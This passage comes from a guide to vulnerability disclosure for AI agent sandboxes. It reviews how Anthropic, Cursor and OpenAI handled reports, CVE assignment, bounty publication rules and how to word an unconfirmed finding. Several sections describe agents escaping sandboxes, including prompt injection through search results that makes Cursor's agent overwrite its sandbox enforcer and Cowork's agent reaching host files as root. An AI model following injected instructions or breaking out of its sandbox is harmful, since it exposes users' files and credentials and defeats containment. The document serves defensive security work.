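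Some recipients save time by not arguing about whether a bug is a vulnerability. A commenter on Stenberg's post who works on HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, wrote that the project now fixes minor bugs early, partly to avoid such disputes. A vendor could likewise remove the directory from every sandbox. That would protect customers from then on, but the vendor would still need to find out whether the listing had already exposed anyone's files.

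### Two reports about Claude Cowork

Even a complete demonstration may not persuade a vendor that its product has a vulnerability. In 2026 two security companies demonstrated attacks on Claude Cowork to Anthropic, but Anthropic accepted neither as a vulnerability under its bounty program.

The first came from Armadin. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the company found a way to run commands as root in the sandbox on Windows and escape its isolation layer. A second flaw removed the network restrictions. Armadin reported this on March 20, and Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. This is a serious argument, since somebody who can already run programs on a computer can often read the user's files without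 using the sandbox.

The second report, from Accomplish AI, is harder to dismiss in this way because the attack started inside the sandbox. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the company, said his team connected a folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac, sent one short message and "watched the agent escape the sandbox". The agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without asking for permission.

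The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that Cowork shared the Mac's file system with its virtual machine through a connection meant only for root. The agent became root through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw. Root access inside a sandbox doesn't normally extend to the host, but here it let the agent reach everything the logged-in user could.

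Wynne, in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*, cites The Hacker News, which reported that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" without a fix. HackerOne uses this status for reports that are useful but don't require action. The press still described roughly 500,000 affected Mac users as exposed until Anthropic "addressed" or "patched" the problem. These words probably refer to a change in how Cowork runs. TechRadar reports that Anthropic made cloud execution the default, and that people who still run Cowork locally must secure their own settings. The change greatly reduces the number of people at risk, but it doesn't fix the local sandbox boundary.

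The closure is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic described its sandboxes two months earlier. Willison (2026) quotes the company's goal of setting "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", whether the threat comes from a user, an attacker or a model that finds a creative path. By that standard, an agent that reads files all over the user's Mac has crossed the boundary.

A bounty program can still cover less than the vendor's design goal. Anthropic excludes widely publicized zero-days until a patch has been available for 30 days. The same policy also says it will consider rewards case by case when the patch is less than seven days old, which doesn't quite fit with the 30-day rule. The exclusion could have applied to the kernel flaw that Accomplish AI used, depending on when the Linux developers released their patch. A vendor can have good reasons not to pay for bugs in other people's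 software, but those bugs put its users in the same danger whether or not it pays for the report.

### Cursor's change of mind

Cursor, the maker of a code editor with an AI agent, first rejected two reports and later treated them as critical. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) gives the account of Cato AI Labs, which found the flaws. Cursor runs the agent's commands in a sandbox on the user's computer. Cato showed that prompt injection, for example through a web search result, could make the agent write files outside the project folder and even replace the program that enforced the sandbox. Later commands then ran without restrictions.

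Cato reported both flaws on February 19, 2026. Cursor rejected them on February 23, saying that its threat model (its account of which attacks the product should resist) did not cover misuse of MCP servers. On February 26 Cato contacted Cursor's security team directly, and the team reopened the reports. Cursor released version 3.0 with both fixes on April 2, six weeks after the first report, but didn't confirm the second fix to Cato until June 1. The flaws received CVE numbers on June 5.

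The only account of the rejection here comes from Ravia, who works for a company that sells security products. Public records do support the outcome. *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the first flaw let an agent write outside the workspace and run code without the sandbox, and that version 3.0 fixed it. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) gives the same outcome for the second flaw and links to Cursor's own advisory. Both records give a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. Cato gives 9.8, which the corresponding values produce in CVSS 3.1, so the two scores probably don't reflect a disagreement.

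When it rejected the report, Cursor objected to how the hostile instructions arrived. The records instead refer to "a malicious agent" and describe what the sandbox allowed it to do, without mentioning MCP servers. The source of the instructions hardly matters to whether the sandbox should contain a hostile agent. There is no public evidence that this argument persuaded Cursor, and Ravia says only that Cato escalated because the flaws were so severe.

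Cato and Accomplish AI each demonstrated, on local machines, an agent escaping its sandbox and writing to the user's files. One vendor issued fixes and CVEs while the other closed the report, so a lack of proof can't explain the difference. The outcome depended at least partly on what each vendor was willing to treat as a broken security promise, and in Cursor's case on a second group of people reviewing the same reports.

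If the vendor has published a description of its isolation boundary, a researcher with an incomplete report can easily prepare for this dispute by quoting the relevant sentence and giving its date. For the directory, a statement such as "each customer's files are separate" would be ideal. The vendor could still conclude that the files are harmless, but it would be harder to claim that customers were never supposed to have separate storage.

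### Which flaws receive a CVE

Cursor's flaws received CVE numbers because people install Cursor's software and have to update it. A confirmed leak in a hosted sandbox may never get one, even if it is more serious.

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority, so it can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. It generally assigns them to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users have to act on, but not to problems on its servers. A flaw must also be exploitable and important. OpenAI doesn't assign numbers to misconfigurations, informational findings or fixes that only add another layer of defence.

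If the directory were in an OpenAI product and the files belonged to other customers, the leak would probably fail this test for two reasons. It would be on OpenAI's servers, and the cause might well be a storage area somebody connected by mistake, which is a misconfiguration. A flaw that let Codex out of its sandbox on a user's laptop would have a much better chance of passing, because a CVE tells people what to update, and customers can't update OpenAI's servers.

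Google, by contrast, issues CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud, and researchers can't opt out. One of them, CVE-2026-2031, covers the problem that Shivram reported. According to VPN Central, it has a CVSS score of 10.0, although Google had already restricted access and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The CVE gives the public a lasting record of a serious flaw, which customers may want when deciding whether to trust a service with their data.

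The lack of a CVE is therefore poor evidence that a vendor rejected a report. CVE counts are also a poor way to compare hosted and local products. Stenberg expects curl to publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, while the vendor of a hosted sandbox could have several isolation failures in a year and publish none.

When OpenAI does assign a number, it often reserves it early, once it has confirmed the issue and begun working on a fix, and tells the reporter. The number stays private until disclosure. A researcher who reports a flaw in Codex can therefore ask whether OpenAI has reserved a number to learn whether it has confirmed the flaw. For a hosted product, the answer will probably be "no" even if OpenAI has confirmed the leak, so it is better to ask directly whether it has. OpenAI also credits reporters on request in any advisory or release notes, and for a hosted flaw that credit may be the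 only public sign that the report was right.

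## What can the researcher do if the report is closed or fixed without notice?

The researcher may never learn who wrote the files in `/srv/batch`. The vendor might not reply, might not find the directory, or might say it is intended. It might also confirm a leak but rate its severity low, or remove the directory without telling anyone. None of these outcomes gives the researcher permission to open a file. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* tells researchers not to retest or probe a vulnerability without the program's approval, which seems to rule out even running the same script again. The researcher should therefore start with the evidence they have already saved.

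### No reply

On HackerOne, the first assessment typically takes two to four business days, and the vendor's own review takes another four to ten days. The automatic acknowledgement shows only that the report arrived. If nothing follows, the researcher should comment on the report to ask for its status. After five more business days without an answer, they can request mediation, in which HackerOne contacts both sides.

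According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, researchers can request mediation only if their "signal", a score based on their earlier reports, is above zero, so a newcomer may not qualify. HackerOne also won't mediate once a report has been closed for three months.

If the vendor doesn't use a platform, the researcher can try another contact at the company and then ask CERT/CC for help reaching it. But CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that staff try to verify a report before accepting it, and may decline even a valid one because of low severity or lack of time. A modest request, such as help finding an engineer who can identify the files, is therefore more likely to succeed than a request to coordinate a response to a leak. The vendor's confidentiality terms still apply, and CERT/CC warns reporters to consider the legal effect of any non-disclosure agreement they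 have signed.

### Closed as not reproducible

An engineer's failure to reproduce an observation can be weak evidence against it. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes AI reports that staff couldn't reproduce even with clear instructions and a video. They couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour occurred about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, an engineer who ran ten new sessions would see nothing about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), and would need 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

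If an engineer doesn't see the directory in ten sessions, chance is a poor explanation, because it appeared in all three of the researcher's sessions. The researcher should ask whether the image, account type or machine has changed, and suggest that the engineer look up session 9A3E in the logs.

The researcher can also offer to run the script once more at an agreed time while the engineer watches the logs. The rerun would produce new evidence without crossing the boundary, but it needs the vendor's approval. If the directory is gone by then, the researcher should report that too. Its absence would show that the listing no longer exposes anything, though it may have in September.

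### Closed as intended behaviour

A vendor may have created the directory on purpose but not meant for customers' files to end up in it. The researcher can check by asking, "Did you intend one customer's session to list files that another customer's session wrote?" If the vendor answers that only its build process writes to the directory, the researcher should accept the closure. If the vendor says yes, the researcher should quote any published promise to keep customers' files separate and ask the vendor to document the exception.

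If the vendor doesn't answer the question, the researcher can ask for a second opinion. Cato got Cursor to reopen two rejected reports by contacting its security team directly. HackerOne forbids contact with a program's staff outside the platform, so a researcher there has to ask first in the report's comments and then through mediation.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, publishes the technical details of flaws that a vendor refuses to fix, along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. The team reasons that a bug the vendor doesn't regard as a security problem is an ordinary bug, which people can usually discuss in public. It credits publishing in these cases with improving vendors' triage.

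Researchers on bounty platforms usually can't publish without permission. HackerOne, for example, requires the program's approval even if the vendor has closed the report as Informative, Duplicate or Not Applicable. But the researcher can still ask the vendor, "Since you consider this intended, do you object to my describing it publicly?" A vendor confident in its answer has little reason to refuse.

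### Confirmed at a lower rating

A lower severity rating may not harm users, because the vendor has at least accepted that something is wrong. The researcher should ask which severity value the vendor changed and why, especially if the vendor is OpenAI, which promises an explanation.

If the vendor bases the lower rating on something only it can see, such as file permissions, the researcher has no good grounds for an appeal unless the vendor's reason contradicts their saved evidence. For example, the vendor might say that only the account that created the directory can list it, although the researcher listed it from two accounts.

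Even then, the researcher should consider what a higher rating would change. If the vendor plans to fix the leak this week anyway, the dispute is mainly about money. Mediation is more worthwhile if the lower rating will delay the fix for months or leave affected customers unaware of the leak.

### Fixed without an announcement

If the directory disappears, the researcher shouldn't treat that as confirmation of a leak, because the vendor may have stopped one or may only have installed a new image. They should ask whether the vendor removed the directory because of the report, whether the directory had held other customers' files and, if so, whether the vendor will tell those customers.

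Users of a hosted product don't have to install the fix, but they may need to know that somebody could have seen their information. Users of a local product also need to know to update. This was the issue in two disputes over Claude Code.

### Aonan Guan's reports on Claude Code

Claude Code's network sandbox is supposed to stop the agent's code from contacting hosts the user hasn't approved. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found two flaws that let code do so anyway. In May 2026 he told Lyons that Anthropic had twice fixed such a flaw silently (*Even Claude agrees*, 2026).

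The 2025 flaw affected people who had set the sandbox to block all outbound traffic. The software instead allowed connections to any host, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Guan says he discovered the flaw independently and reported it through HackerOne on November 21, three days after another developer had raised it on GitHub. Anthropic released a fix for Claude Code on November 26. Guan complains that the release notes mentioned only a fix to how the sandbox's proxy looked up internet addresses and didn't indicate that it concerned security.

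The flaw received a CVE, but for `sandbox-runtime`, the open-source library that Claude Code uses. Genevois Informatique's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), shows that GitHub assigned the CVE and reserved its number on December 2. The advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), dated December 4, includes thanks to the developer who had raised the flaw on GitHub. Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, and says Anthropic replied that the root cause was in the library.

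Anthropic had a reason for assigning the CVE number to the component that contained the flaw, but many Claude Code users don't know that library's name and wouldn't think to search for it. Guan compared the case with a flaw in React, a library for building web interfaces. The makers of React and of Next.js, a product built on it, both published advisories. Anthropic could have kept the single CVE and still warned Claude Code users with a sentence in the release notes.

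Guan also considers the CVE's severity score of 1.8 too low. The values in Genevois Informatique's copy describe an attacker who already has high privileges and can cause only a limited loss of confidentiality. That seems inconsistent with the advice in FIRST's CVSS 3.1 guide to score a library for the reasonable worst case. An attacker who hid instructions in a web page could use the agent to send out passwords without an account on the user's computer.

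The 2026 flaw let code bypass a user's list of approved hosts. Guan reported it on April 3, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. He objected that the company had neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the flaw first. The company had published the fix in the library's public code on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90, and SecurityWeek doesn't explain the difference.

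If Anthropic's dates are right, it had good reason to close the report as a duplicate, but that doesn't resolve Guan's complaint about users. By his account, the flaw had existed since October 20, 2025, and without an advisory, people who had relied on the list for five months had no reason to check their logs or replace passwords that might have leaked. SecurityWeek reports no explanation from Anthropic for the missing advisory. Anthropic had described the sandbox at launch as a beta research preview, which may have made some users more cautious, but they couldn't have learned from that which protection had failed.

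A silent fix also doesn't hide the flaw from attackers when the code is public. Google Project Zero considers a public source patch usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, which also finds flaws, treats any published patch as public disclosure. Attackers could study Anthropic's fix from March 27, while users who didn't know about it had no particular reason to update.

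### When may the researcher publish?

Guan could demonstrate the flaws on his own machine, so he had facts to publish when he disagreed with Anthropic. The researcher with the directory has only an observation and may also need permission to describe it.

The table compares two vendors' bounty terms with OpenAI's terms for its own findings, HackerOne's default rules, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Google Project Zero's terms. HackerOne's rules come from its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, which it last revised on July 27, 2026.

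| Terms | When the finding may become public | Publication without the vendor's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | After Anthropic's written confirmation | No provision |
| OpenAI's bounty | After OpenAI's authorization, which it aims to give within 90 days of receiving the report | No provision |
| OpenAI's findings in other people's software | No strict timeline | Possible if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or probably won't act |
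| HackerOne's default setting | Within 30 days for a resolved report, if nobody objects | Possible after 180 days without a reply to a formal request, unless the program forbids it |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the initial report, with exceptions | Yes |
| Google Project Zero | 30 days after a timely fix, or 90 days after the report if there is none | Yes |

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but its policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic must first confirm the vulnerability or the permission to publish. If it must confirm the vulnerability, a researcher whose report it rejects could wait forever. The researcher should ask for written permission to publish.

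OpenAI's 90 days are a target, so a researcher can't assume permission to publish once they have passed. The program also follows Bugcrowd's standard terms. *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026), a critical comparison by a researcher who uses several bounty platforms, found no deadline in those terms for a vendor to answer a request to publish, and no way to appeal a refusal.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. It usually seeks consent before publishing, but may publish without consent if there is a material disagreement about severity or patching. Its bounty rules give no such right to a researcher who disagrees with OpenAI about severity. The difference is partly justified because people can often protect software they run themselves once they know of a flaw, while they can do little about OpenAI's servers. That justification is weaker for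 Codex, which runs on users' own computers.

The earlier version of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* applied the 180-day rule, a researcher's last resort for publishing, when a vendor was unable or unwilling to give a disclosure timeline. The current rule applies only if the vendor hasn't responded to a formal request and the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days, so a vendor can now prevent publication by replying with a refusal. Even if nobody replies, Anthropic's ban on disclosure before confirmation may block publication, because HackerOne lets a program's policy override the rule.

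A researcher who considers publication essential should check the program's disclosure setting before submitting. According to binreaper, they can't later withdraw a report from a platform to disclose it independently. If they publish against the rules, they could lose their account and possibly the vendor's safe harbor.

### Does a deadline suit a lead?

Deadlines have worked well for confirmed flaws. Google Project Zero adopted them after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date, during which many fixes took over six months. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws it reported, including a 14-day extension in some cases. The team also applies the deadline to Google. Its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed six overdue reports on November 3, 2026, five of them about Google's Android and Pixel products.

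Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed description of a flaw its researchers have analysed. Once published, the description helps others test their systems and judge the danger. But if the researcher published the directory listing after 90 days, customers would have no patch to install, and an attacker would know where to look. There might also have been no flaw to fix.

When Claude finds a flaw in open-source software, Anthropic starts the maintainers' deadline for fixing it once somebody has validated the flaw. Its dashboard calls crashes and hypotheses that nobody has yet triaged "candidates". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally excludes reports from outside researchers, so they can't claim these timelines. If the researcher also started the vendor's deadline at validation, they would avoid publishing the directory prematurely.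 But only the vendor can validate this lead, so a vendor that never investigated it would never face a deadline.

The researcher can instead propose a date for an answer. If they sent the report on September 24, they could write, "Could you let me know by December 23 whether your build process wrote the files?" This gives the vendor 90 days, which is generous for looking something up, and makes no threat. If the vendor confirms a leak, the two can agree on a publication date. If the date passes without an answer, the researcher still won't know whether the leak is real, but they can seek mediation or, where the terms allow it, help from a coordinator.

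### Early warning or false alarm?

Customers whose files may be in the directory have a strong interest in hearing about it early, because they could stop uploading confidential work while the vendor investigates. But a false alarm could make many people abandon a safe product, needlessly damage the vendor and leave users less willing to believe the next warning.

Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the relevant dates within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds technical details to avoid helping attackers. The main purpose is to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. Willis admits that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws only they can fix. A company that runs its own hosted sandbox is often in that position.

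Withholding details also works less well for the directory. Project Zero argues that attackers gain little from knowing that a large program has an unspecified flaw. But anyone can list a sandbox's folders in a minute, so a notice about "an unexplained directory in Example Assistant" could be enough for someone to find it, even without the path. While the directory still exists, the researcher shouldn't name the product in public without the vendor's agreement.

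A commenter in *Policy and Disclosure*, an online discussion of the trial, recalled an older custom in which researchers announced a serious flaw and published a checksum of their report. Readers could later check that the report had existed on that date. The researcher with the directory could publish a checksum of their own report without naming the vendor or claiming a flaw. This would record when they wrote it, though it wouldn't warn anyone.

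The case for a public warning is weak here because the vendor has said that sandbox code can't read the files and that at most their names are exposed. It would be stronger if the contents were readable and the vendor had ignored the report for months. Even then, contacting a coordinator would be the better next step, because a coordinator can press the vendor without alerting attackers. Evidence that someone is already exploiting a leak would justify moving faster. CERT/CC shortens its schedule in such cases, and Google Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days.

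### Publishing an unconfirmed finding

Suppose the vendor closes the report on October 5 as intended behaviour without saying who wrote the files. It then removes the directory and gives the researcher permission to publish. An accurate account could begin like this:

> **Unexplained directory in Example Assistant's sandbox: no leak confirmed**
>
> In September 2026, Example Assistant's code sandbox listed files I had not created, on two accounts I own. I opened none of them and don't know whether they belonged to the vendor or to other customers. The vendor says the directory was intended and that code in the sandbox could not read the files. It has since removed the directory but has not told me who wrote the files.

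The headline includes the most important limit on the claim. "Did Example Assistant leak customers' files?" would let the researcher suggest a leak without taking responsibility for the claim. SecurityWeek's headline about Guan's 2026 report uses the words "Silently Patches", but Anthropic's statement that it had fixed the flaw before he reported it comes at the end of the article, so people who read only the headline would miss a central part of the dispute.

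The researcher should send the vendor a draft and ask for factual corrections. Google regularly comments on drafts that researchers share, and sums up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence". The published text should include the vendor's answer even if the researcher finds it unconvincing. CERT/CC's own notes include vendors' statements that disagree with its assessment.

The account should leave out the script, the directory's path and the file names, because the vendor may have removed the directory from most of its machines but not all, or another product may have the same problem. On HackerOne, the researcher can request limited disclosure, which publishes a summary and timeline but hides comments and attachments. The vendor can change this to full disclosure, so the researcher should check the attachments for anything sensitive before making the request.

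If the vendor later shows that its build process wrote the files, the researcher should correct the headline and summary first, add a dated note explaining the change, and send the correction to any publication that repeated the story. If the vendor confirms that the files belonged to other customers, the researcher should add that fact with its date and leave the original statement of uncertainty in place, because they didn't know this in September.
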